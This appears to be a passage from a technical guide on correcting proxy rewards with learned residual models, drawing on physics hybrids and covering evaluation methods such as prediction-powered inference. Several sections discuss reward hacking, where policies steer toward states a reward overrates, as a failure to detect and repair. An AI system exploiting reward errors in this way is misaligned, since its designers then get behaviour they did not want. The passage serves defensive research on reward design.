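With r = 2 the extrapolation is nearly perfect, because the work lost to friction at low effort is proportional to the square of the effort. An engineer might know this from theory. They could also learn it from measurements at low effort, but only if the noise is small compared with the tiny correction there.

Li and Xiong's method requires less from the user, who only has to name a region where the simulator is close to the truth. The method assumes that the correction averages zero there. One of their tests estimates gravity, whose true value in the example is 10, from a falling ball, using a simulator that ignores air resistance. Ordinary fitting gives 7.41, and assuming that the correction averages zero over the whole one-second fall gives 7.76. Limiting the assumption to the first half-second, when the ball is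 slow and air resistance is weak, gives 8.94.

A reward designer can use the same idea to divide the reward between b and g. The designer first fits the scale b to labels from behaviour on which the proxy is trustworthy, such as ordinary episodes from a reference policy, then holds b fixed and fits the correction g to all the labels. If the designer instead fits b and g together to all the labels, b may shrink to compensate for errors in a few exploited states, giving the proxy too little weight everywhere else.

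### TossingBot

*TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest success with a robot. A robot arm picks objects out of a bin and throws them into boxes beyond its reach. A ballistic formula gives the release speed that would land an ideal point mass in the target box. A neural network uses images of the objects to predict a correction to this speed for each possible grasp. The correction is needed because a screwdriver held by its shaft swings forward and leaves the gripper faster than expected, while air resistance slows a ping-pong ball.

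Every throw provides a numerical label for the correction, even one that misses its box. The researchers can calculate the ballistic speed for the spot where the object landed and subtract it from the speed the robot used.

After 15,000 training steps, Zeng and colleagues moved the boxes so that no test position overlapped with a training position. The learned baseline was a network that predicted the whole release speed, trained first to reproduce the ballistic formula and then on throws. The table gives the percentage of throws with training objects that landed in the right box.

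| Method | Simulation, old positions | Simulation, new positions | Real robot, old positions | Real robot, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned speed | 56.2 | 26.5 | 54.2 | 32.7 |
| Ballistic formula | 82.6 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Formula plus correction | 88.6 | 87.2 | 84.7 | 83.9 |

The corrected formula lost about 1 point when the boxes moved, while the learned network lost more than 20. Training the network on the formula first didn't prevent the larger drop, presumably because later training changed the same weights. This is further evidence for keeping the original model separate instead of fine-tuning a copy of it.

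The correction transfers well to longer throws because the physics formula supplies the extra speed they need. Suppose an object always leaves the gripper 5% faster than the gripper moves, and the training boxes are at most 1.3 metres away. At that distance, a throw at 45 degrees needs a release speed of 3.57 metres per second, so the gripper should move at 3.40 and the correction is −0.17. If the box is then moved to 1.5 metres, the formula with the same correction lands the object about 1 centimetre too far, while a learned speed that stays at 3.40 lands it 20 centimetres short. The boxes' openings measured 25 by 15 centimetres, so a throw aimed at the centre would go in with the first error and miss with the second.

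Moving the boxes to new positions is a milder test than moving them farther away than in training, since a new position can lie between old ones. New objects were a harder test in simulation, where the success rate fell to 66.5% with the corrected formula and 50.0% with the formula alone. On the real robot, which was trained with more than 80 objects, the corrected formula still succeeded in 82.3% of throws with unfamiliar objects.

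### Molecules

An accurate calculation of a molecule's energy can take far longer than an approximate one, so quantum chemists run the accurate method on a small sample of molecules and learn a correction from the difference between the two results. Ramakrishnan, Dral and colleagues named this approach Δ-machine learning in *Big Data Meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations* (2015). They trained corrections on 1% and 10% of 134,000 organic molecules and used them to predict the enthalpies (a measure of energy) of the rest.

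This is good evidence that a useful correction can be learned from a small number of hard-to-obtain labels. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the remaining molecules came from the same collection and none had more than nine atoms other than hydrogen. A correction that works on these molecules could still fail on a protein, or on a molecule whose bonds are stretched halfway through a reaction.

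### The atmosphere in a warmer climate

Climate models have to extrapolate because nobody has measurements from the future climate. NeuralGCM combines equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere with neural networks for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) found that the model followed observed climate measures for decades when they supplied the sea temperatures.

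The researchers then raised the sea temperature in the simulations. The simulated atmosphere responded roughly as expected to 1 or 2 degrees of warming, but not to 4 degrees. The simulations with warmer seas also drifted over time. The researchers state that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. The equations of motion still hold in a warmer world, but the networks receive temperatures and humidities that were rare or absent in their training data.

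Drift is a particular danger for simulations because each step starts from the result of the previous one. An error of 0.001 degrees per hour would add up to almost 9 degrees in a year if nothing in the model counteracted it. A reward model doesn't take its own output as input. But an agent's rewards are summed, so an error of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 points if the agent can stay in the same place for 1,000 steps.

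Changing the networks' inputs can help them extrapolate. Warm air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree, so 4 degrees of warming can raise the amount of vapour by about 30%, beyond anything in the training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a percentage of the maximum the air can hold, stays on the same 0 to 100% scale. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, rescaled inputs in this way, and their networks stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models. However, they tested the networks' individual predictions, and accurate predictions don't guarantee a stable simulation.

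### Rivers in record floods

Hydrologists have good physical models of rivers, good learned models and hybrids of the two, so all three can be compared. In most of the recent hybrids, the network sets constants inside the physical equations, such as how much water the soil can hold, rather than adding a correction to the final answer. The comparison is therefore less direct evidence about rewards than TossingBot is.

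The equations make the model account for all the water, so rain that the soil can't absorb must run off. Suppose the soil in a valley can absorb 60 millimetres of rain. An ordinary storm of 80 millimetres leaves 20 to run off into the river, while a record storm of 200 leaves 140, so 2.5 times the rain produces 7 times the runoff. A hybrid model that has correctly learned the soil's capacity from ordinary storms will also predict the runoff from the record storm correctly. If it has wrongly learned a capacity of 100 millimetres, because those storms rarely filled the soil, it will still predict too small a flood.

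A learned model has no such accounting, and its structure may limit its largest prediction. The model is usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes weather data as a sequence. Its internal outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the predicted flow is usually a weighted sum of them. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 40 and there is no constant term, the network can't predict a flow above 40, however much rain falls. The tanh limit that Cao and colleagues place on their correction caps it in the same way.

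Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of model in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*. They trained their hybrid on a standard set of American river basins with data from 1991 to 2003, the same period as for the LSTM, and tested the models on data from 2009 to 2018. In the table, an overall score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average flow.

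| Model | Overall score | Bias in high flows |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: National Water Model | 0.545 | 17.1% |
| Learned: LSTM | 0.726 | 16.8% |
| Hybrid | 0.710 | 13.4% |

The LSTM was slightly better overall, but the hybrid was better in high flows. The hybrid's advantage was larger for floods expected less than once a century. The LSTM's median error in the height of the peak was 59.4%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower.

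Two features of the test make this result less decisive. The LSTM and the hybrid used different rainfall data, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers also split the data by year rather than by flood size. A flood this rare probably exceeded anything in the same river's training record, but a network trained on many rivers may have seen comparable floods elsewhere.

A second comparison, across 2,831 river gauges, used the same rainfall data for all the models. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model predicted the peak of a severe flood to within 20% of its size and 3 hours of its timing. The hybrid did so for 33% more floods than the National Water Model, which is a physical model, and 159% more than a learned model that the government uses. The physical model therefore predicted about twice as many peaks as the learned one. But the learned model was weak, with an overall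 score of only 0.359, so its failures are weak evidence of how a good LSTM would perform.

The hybrid failed in big storms when its equations omitted a process. In an extreme downpour, rain can fall faster than the soil absorbs it and run off even though the soil isn't full. Yang and colleagues built versions with and without this kind of runoff. The two scored almost the same overall (0.710 and 0.706), but the version without it had larger errors at flood peaks and predicted far too little water in some small basins. Omitting a process can therefore cause large errors in extreme conditions even if it does little harm in ordinary ones.

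In the strictest test, reported in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025), Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues removed large floods from training by withholding every year in which a river's flow exceeded the level expected about once in five years. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) reports that the learned and hybrid models both underestimated the largest flows. The hybrid did slightly better in the most extreme cases, but its physical equations weren't enough to prevent the underestimation.

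Learned models do not always fail in record floods. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM extrapolated well to the flood caused by Hurricane Harvey and was more accurate in heavy rain than a detailed physical model. Neither model had been tuned extensively, and the LSTM's success depended on suitable regularisation and a good choice of rain gauges. One hurricane is not enough to establish how often this would work.

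### What was new in each test, and which model won

| Test | New in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple machine | Effort above the measured range | More data didn't help a correction with a plain prior |
| Robot throws | Box positions | Corrected formula first, formula second, learned network last |
| Molecules | Other molecules from the same collection | Correction accurate, with little extrapolation needed |
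| NeuralGCM | Seas 4 degrees warmer | Hybrid's response departed from expectations |
| Rivers, 2026 | Later years, including very rare floods | Hybrid best at peaks, LSTM slightly better overall |
| Rivers, 2025 | Floods above the five-year level | Hybrid slightly ahead, but both too low |
| Hurricane Harvey | One extreme storm | LSTM ahead of the physical model, no hybrid tested |

Physics models with learned corrections usually did at least as well as purely learned models when conditions changed, but their advantage was large only for the robot, where the ballistic formula accounted for almost everything that changed. In the warmer climate, the learned correction had to account for much of the change.

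### Conditions for a correction to transfer

Extrapolation first requires a physical part that remains valid in the new range. The ballistic formula works as well at 1.5 metres as at 1.3, whereas a straight line describes the simple machine less accurately as friction grows. A designer can likewise ask whether each term of a proxy would still measure something worth having in the new states. The distance between a robot's hand and an object probably would, but average speed stops being a good measure of short commutes once cars learn to block the on-ramp.

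The correction's inputs should also stay within the range covered by the labels. TossingBot's correction depends mainly on the object and the grasp, which don't change when a box moves. For a robot reward, this suggests describing states by relative quantities, such as the distance from the gripper to the object, instead of absolute coordinates, so that the correction can still apply when the table is in a different place. The correction then can't learn about anything tied to one location, such as a fragile shelf, unless a designer who knows about the shelf adds the distance to it as an input.

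Constraints such as conservation of water can keep a model's predictions sensible where it has no data. Some rewards have a similar constraint. In the vacuum cleaner example, the robot can't remove more dirt than the floor held at the start. A designer can build this in by making the total credit for dirt equal the decrease in dirt on the floor. This rules out the correction that only removed credit for re-collected dirt, even if nobody has labelled an episode that ends with spilled dirt on the floor.

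Such constraints are easiest to find for quantities one can count, like dirt, money or energy, and much harder to find for politeness or good medical advice.

### Where the analogy fails

A physical simulator works in new conditions because the same laws of nature apply there, but no such law guarantees that a hand-written reward will match what people want in new situations. If a designer gives a robot 1 point per unit of dirt, people might not value the thousandth unit as much as the first, or value it at all if the robot had to wake a baby to collect it. Even a perfect description of people's preferences in ordinary situations might not determine what they would want in a strange one, so the designer may have to ask them.

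The two fields also use their predictions differently. Errors in a forecast don't affect the weather, but optimizing a policy steers it toward states that its reward overrates. Suppose an agent operates the simple machine at any effort from 0 to 10, and its reward is the work done minus 0.45 per unit of effort. The best choice is an effort of about 4, which earns a reward of 0.37. The uncorrected simulator, with a slope of 0.571, is accurate to within 0.12 units of work at every effort up to 4, which might satisfy a forecaster working in that range. But because 0.571 is more than 0.45, an agent using the simulator expects every extra unit of effort to increase its reward, so it chooses 10. It expects a reward of 1.21 and gets -0.17.

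Learned corrections to rewards will therefore probably work less well than the evidence from physics suggests. A hydrologist can report the median error over many floods, and a few bad predictions hardly change it. But if a policy can reach a state whose reward is greatly overestimated, that one error can matter more than all the other predictions together. Chemists have the same problem when they use a corrected energy calculation to search for the best molecule instead of predicting the energies of molecules on a given list.

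TossingBot also optimises its behaviour, but benefits from it. Zeng and colleagues trained its choice of grasps on whether throws landed in the right box, so the robot could learn to avoid grasps whose throws were hard to predict. Each attempt ended with a measurement of the true outcome, whereas a policy trained on a corrected reward usually gets none until somebody labels its behaviour.

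## Testing the corrected reward before and during training

Testing the correction requires labels that were not used to fit it. It is best to set some aside at the start, perhaps 200 out of 1,000, and to keep collecting a few more for as long as the policy changes.

### Four arms on the same label budget

The main experiment compares policies trained on four rewards: the proxy alone, a reward learned from scratch, a fine-tuned proxy, and the proxy plus a correction. The last three use the same number of labels. The table gives invented success rates for four tasks. Policies trained on the corrected reward reach 85% on every task, but for a different reason on each.

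| Arm | The proxy is enough | The labels are enough | Any combination works | A separate correction helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 85% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Reward from scratch | 40% | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned proxy | 85% | 85% | 85% | 40% |
| Proxy plus correction | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Only the last column is evidence for a residual reward model. Without the proxy-alone arm, the designer can't tell whether the proxy was already good enough or the task needs both the proxy and the labels. Without the reward learned from scratch, they can't tell whether the labels were enough by themselves. Without the fine-tuned proxy, they can't tell whether the gain came from the residual correction in particular or would have come from any way of combining the proxy and the labels.

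The two main studies leave gaps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned proxy, so their results support combining a proxy with preferences but can't show that the correction should stay separate. Cao and colleagues tried all four kinds of reward on the button task, but they fine-tuned the demonstration proxy, while their discussion of training on a proxy alone focuses mainly on hand-written proxies, such as the distance from hand to object.

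A hand-written proxy has no weights to fine-tune, so the designer can first train a network to reproduce the proxy's scores and then fine-tune that network on preferences. This resembles the learned baseline in the TossingBot experiments.

The arms should also match in training steps, starting weights, exploration and any pre-trained parts. In the image-based robot tasks, for example, the demonstration proxy lost its lead once every method had the same encoder. Both arms should also get the same tuning, as they did in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study. They searched the same learning rates, training lengths and network sizes for corrections and for rewards learned from scratch, and chose the settings with the lowest loss on held-out preferences. However, the tuning data included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Any labels used for tuning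 should count towards the budget.

### Holding out regions and policies

The usual way to test a reward model is to hold out a random fifth of the labelled pairs. This works badly when the same trajectories appear in many pairs. In the tomato gridworld, each round compares 19 trajectories from one policy with 19 from another, which gives 361 labelled pairs. Each trajectory in a held-out pair appears in 18 other pairs, and the chance that none of those is in the training set is less than one in a trillion. A network can therefore score well on the held-out pairs by memorising a total for each trajectory.

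Holding out whole trajectories removes this overlap. If the designer withholds 4 of the 19 trajectories from each policy, 225 pairs remain for training and 16 for testing, and the 120 pairs that combine a withheld trajectory with a training one go unused. That is a large loss of data, but the 16 test pairs are more informative than 72 pairs held out at random.

A stricter test is to hold out all the labels from one region or one policy. For a robot arm, the designer could fit the correction to clips in which the object starts on the left of the table and test it on clips in which the object starts on the right. To hold out a policy, the designer fits the correction to labels from the earlier policies and tests it on labels from the newest one. Holding out a policy is more useful during training, because the next policy will also differ from all those in the data. After the test, the designer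 can refit the correction to all the labels.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what a random split can miss. An agent moves in a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside half and an outside half by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favours staying inside. The policy that produced the clips mostly stayed inside, and the learned reward contained spurious high values in the outside half. A random hold-out would have consisted mainly of inside clips, so it would have done little to reveal these errors. The grid is an extreme case, because the network received each cell as a separate input, with no information about which cells were close together.

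### Accuracy on the pairs that the proxy gets wrong

Overall accuracy averages over pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly and pairs that need a correction. The table shows a corrected reward's results on 1,000 held-out pairs.

| Held-out pairs | Number | Proxy correct | Corrected reward correct | Accuracy of corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy ranks correctly | 850 | 850 | 825 | 97% |
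| Proxy ranks wrongly | 150 | 0 | 75 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 900 | 90% |

Half of the proxy's mistakes remain, and the correction has introduced 25 new ones, despite the overall figure of 90%. If the remaining mistakes include the exploit that the policy uses, training will go wrong almost as it did before.

Label errors make the second row hard to interpret. Suppose people mislabel 10% of pairs at random. The proxy then disagrees with the label on 135 of the 150 pairs that it ranks wrongly, and also on 85 of the 850 that it ranks correctly. Even a perfect reward would agree with the labels on only 135 of these 220 pairs, or 61%. Before concluding that the correction is at fault, the designer can ask two more people about each of the 220 pairs and keep only those where the majority still disagrees with the proxy. This takes 440 more labels and raises the score of a perfect reward to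 about 89%.

The group of misranked pairs is also small. With 150 pairs, the standard error of a 50% accuracy is about 4 percentage points, and with 20 pairs it is 11. If the proxy ranks most random pairs correctly, PBRR's comparisons with a reference policy should reveal more of the proxy's mistakes than random pairs would.

### Estimating a policy's true return

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how well the trained policy performs. The designer needs the policy's average true return, but scoring enough episodes by hand to estimate it may be impractical. Prediction-powered inference estimates the average by combining a few hand-scored episodes with proxy scores for many more. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine-learning predictions. It generalises a method that survey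 statisticians have long used.

The designer runs the policy for n + N episodes, computes the proxy return for all of them, and has people score n of them. The estimate is

mean proxy return on the N unlabelled episodes + mean of (true − proxy) on the n labelled episodes

The second term corrects the proxy's average error. If the proxy overrates every episode by 5 points, the second term uses the labels to remove those 5 points from the estimate. The proxy only has to rise and fall with the true return from one episode to the next.

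A proxy in the wrong units can make this estimate worse than using the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem with a scale λ fitted to the data:

mean true return on the n labelled episodes + λ · (mean proxy return on the N episodes − mean proxy return on the n episodes)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. The best value is Cov(true, proxy) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(proxy)), which is close to 0 when the proxy carries no information. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the resulting variance, which is equivalent to

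(σ² / n) · (1 − ρ² · N / (n + N))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true return and ρ its correlation with the proxy. The table takes σ = 1, 100 labelled episodes and 10,000 unlabelled ones.

| Correlation | Standard error | Labels needed without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 505 |
| 0.7 | 0.072 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 133 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 |

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy's standard deviation is 2, so λ is about 0.45. The labelled episodes have an average true return of 6.2 and an average proxy return of 9.0, while the unlabelled ones have an average proxy return of 8.7. Because the labelled episodes have a slightly higher average proxy return, the correction lowers the estimate to 6.2 + 0.45 × (8.7 − 9.0) ≈ 6.07, with a 95% interval of about ±0.09. With λ = 1, the standard error would be 0.12, which is larger than the 0.10 from labels alone.

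The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled episodes are random samples from the same distribution. Reusing labels from last week's policy violates this assumption. If the proxy overrated that policy by 1 point and overrates the new one by 6, the estimate for the new policy will be 5 points too high. Labelling only the episodes that look suspicious also biases the result, unless the designer knows each episode's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly.

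The proxy must also be independent of the labels used in the estimate. A formula written in advance meets this condition, but a correction trained on the same 100 labels does not. Chen and colleagues suggest cross-fitting to avoid this problem. In a five-fold version, the designer fits the correction to 80 labels, uses it to predict the other 20, and repeats until every label has a prediction from a model not trained on it.

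The estimate can still be wrong when disasters are rare. If 1% of episodes end with a return 50 points below normal, a sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If the sample contains none and the proxy also misses them, the estimate is about 0.5 too high and the stated interval is far too narrow.

When the designer has only preferences, the same formula can estimate a win rate. The label is 1 if a person prefers the new policy's episode to the reference policy's and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward gives the predicted probability that the label is 1.

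The designer can also use the method to compare two of the four arms, by starting both policies in the same states and applying the formula to the differences in return. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a true gap of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 200 labelled pairs of episodes without the proxy, or about 38 if the proxy's differences correlate at 0.9 with the true differences. Chen and colleagues warn that this correlation can be very different from the correlation within each policy, so the designer should measure it on a pilot sample.

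*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently checked the method and found that its intervals had the promised coverage, whereas an earlier way of correcting predictions needed very strong assumptions. Researchers have since used the method to evaluate models, and *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites work that uses it to rank language models.

The savings in robotics have been modest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, treat real trials as the labels and simulated trials as the predictions. They recreate each real set-up in the simulator and choose at random which set-ups to run on the robot. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%. In the formula above, that would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.5, although their intervals are more conservative because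 they hold for any number of trials. In another case they report, the simulator was too unrealistic to help.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead actively chooses the camera viewpoint, table height and object position for each of at most 100 real trials. This may find weaknesses sooner, but a designer can't put the results into the formula as if they were a random sample.

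### Curves to watch during training

The designer can use each new batch of labels to test the current reward before training on it, which requires no extra labels. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for a batch of 50 is about 4 percentage points, so an average over the last four batches is less noisy. The designer should plot accuracy separately for pairs the proxy ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly.

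Accuracy matters most where the predicted reward is high, because the policy moves there. Bai and colleagues, cited by McKinney and colleagues, found that a reward model for a language model predicted human preferences less well on answers it scored highly. A designer can check for the same pattern by plotting accuracy for the top tenth of predicted returns.

Another useful curve is the size of the correction relative to the proxy, measured simply as the standard deviation of g across recent states divided by that of the scaled proxy. If the ratio is 0.1, the policy is still training on something close to the proxy, and if it is 3, the learned term decides most rankings. The correlation between g and the proxy helps to explain a large ratio. When the correlation is near −1, a ratio near 1 means the correction is cancelling the proxy, and a ratio near 2 means it is reversing the proxy, since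 g ≈ −2r₀.

Cao and colleagues' training curves for the button task show a correction overcoming a negated proxy. For the first 30,000 steps, during which the labeller judged about 300 pairs, the negated proxy made up most of the total reward. Ranking accuracy neared 100% within 50,000 steps. The correction then quickly outweighed the proxy, and the policy learned to press the button, which lowered the negated proxy's return. A falling proxy return is therefore not a problem if accuracy is high. It is a bad sign if the correction keeps growing while accuracy on fresh labels stays flat, because the correction is then changing the reward without making it agree better with people.

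These researchers measured accuracy against the true reward, but a designer can measure it only against the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect reward will have a measured accuracy of about 90%.

The designer should also track how far the policy has moved from the labelled states. There is no standard threshold, but the designer can compute one from the labelled data. After scaling the inputs to equal variance, the designer measures the distance from each labelled state to the nearest labelled state from a different episode, and uses the 95th percentile of these distances as the threshold. If 40% of the policy's current states are farther than this from every labelled state, instead of the expected 5%, the next labels should come from those states. For images or text, distances between the reward model's internal features are more meaningful than distances between raw inputs.

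Every few updates, the designer can use 50 to 100 labels to compute a prediction-powered estimate of the true return and plot it beside the corrected return. If the corrected return keeps rising while the estimate falls, the policy is exploiting an error in the corrected reward, and the designer should go back to the best earlier checkpoint.

### Training new policies on the finished reward

A policy can perform well even when the reward it was trained on is poor. It may have learned most of its behaviour from earlier versions of the reward, and the final version may be accurate only for behaviour close to what the policy already does. McKinney and colleagues test for this by freezing the final reward and training a randomly initialised policy on it.

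One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on its forward speed and the effort it uses. They learned rewards from scratch with 2,000 simulated comparisons, using PEBBLE without its exploration phase, which is also the starting point for the method of Cao and colleagues. They varied only how long the original policy trained between batches of labels, for a total of 1 to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on every reward.

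More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed fast running, while with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the 8-million-step dataset has too few examples of the transition from bad to good, where every new policy has to begin. They didn't find the effect in a small grid world.

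In the two-room grid, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward networks fixed this and hardly changed the original policy's performance. A designer who looked only at the original policy would have seen no reason to use the ensemble.

Measuring the reward's error directly cannot replace retraining. McKinney and colleagues also computed the EPIC distance, which compares two rewards after removing differences in scale and potential-based shaping. In the small grid world, this distance began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but the newly trained policies didn't get worse. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, so it is useful only in benchmarks.

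A proxy could make retraining more reliable because it gives a new policy some guidance in states that the labels barely cover. The evidence so far is encouraging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained policies on rewards repaired by PBRR in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, with three seeds, and the policies were near-optimal in all three tasks. However, they describe starting every policy in these tasks from the reference policy's weights during repair. If the retrained policies also started there, they skipped the early stage of training at which McKinney's policies failed.

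The researchers also trained the new policies for longer than during the repair. Performance improved in the pandemic task and held up in the traffic task, but it eventually deteriorated in the insulin task, after many more steps than the repair had used. To save computing time, the researchers had shortened training during the repair, to 150 iterations of 10,000 steps for insulin, or about 260 simulated episodes. An exploit that takes longer to discover would not have appeared in the labelled trajectories.

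Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This limit is sensible as a temporary measure, but the error remains in the reward, and a better training algorithm might exploit it in fewer steps. Where possible, the designer should train one policy for three or four times the planned length, label what it does, and refit the correction. If the project needs only one policy in one environment, and that policy passes the tests, the designer can keep the policy and discard the reward.

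### Symptoms and responses

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected reward does no better than the proxy alone | The labels don't show the proxy's errors, or the correction has reached its limit | Add comparisons with a reference policy, or raise the limit |
| A reward from scratch does as well or better on held-out policies, across several seeds | The proxy has little useful information | Drop the proxy |
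| The correction cancels the proxy, with a ratio near 1 and a correlation near −1 | The proxy is irrelevant to the task, or its scale is far too large | Fit a scale, and drop the proxy if the scale is near zero |
| The correction reverses the proxy, with a ratio near 2 and a correlation near −1 | Sign error | Fix the code and refit |
| Overall accuracy is high, but accuracy is near 50% where the proxy is wrong | Too few such pairs, or wrong labels | Relabel the disputed pairs, then collect more of them |
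| Accuracy is high on a random hold-out and low on a new region or policy | The correction extrapolates badly | Label the new states, or use relative inputs |
| Corrected return rises while estimated true return falls | Reward hacking | Return to an earlier checkpoint and label the recent episodes |
| The original policy works, but new ones fail | Too few labels on poor and middling behaviour | Label episodes from early in training, and average several networks |
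| Performance falls with longer training | An exploit that takes time to find | Limit the training steps until the long-trained policy's behaviour has labels |
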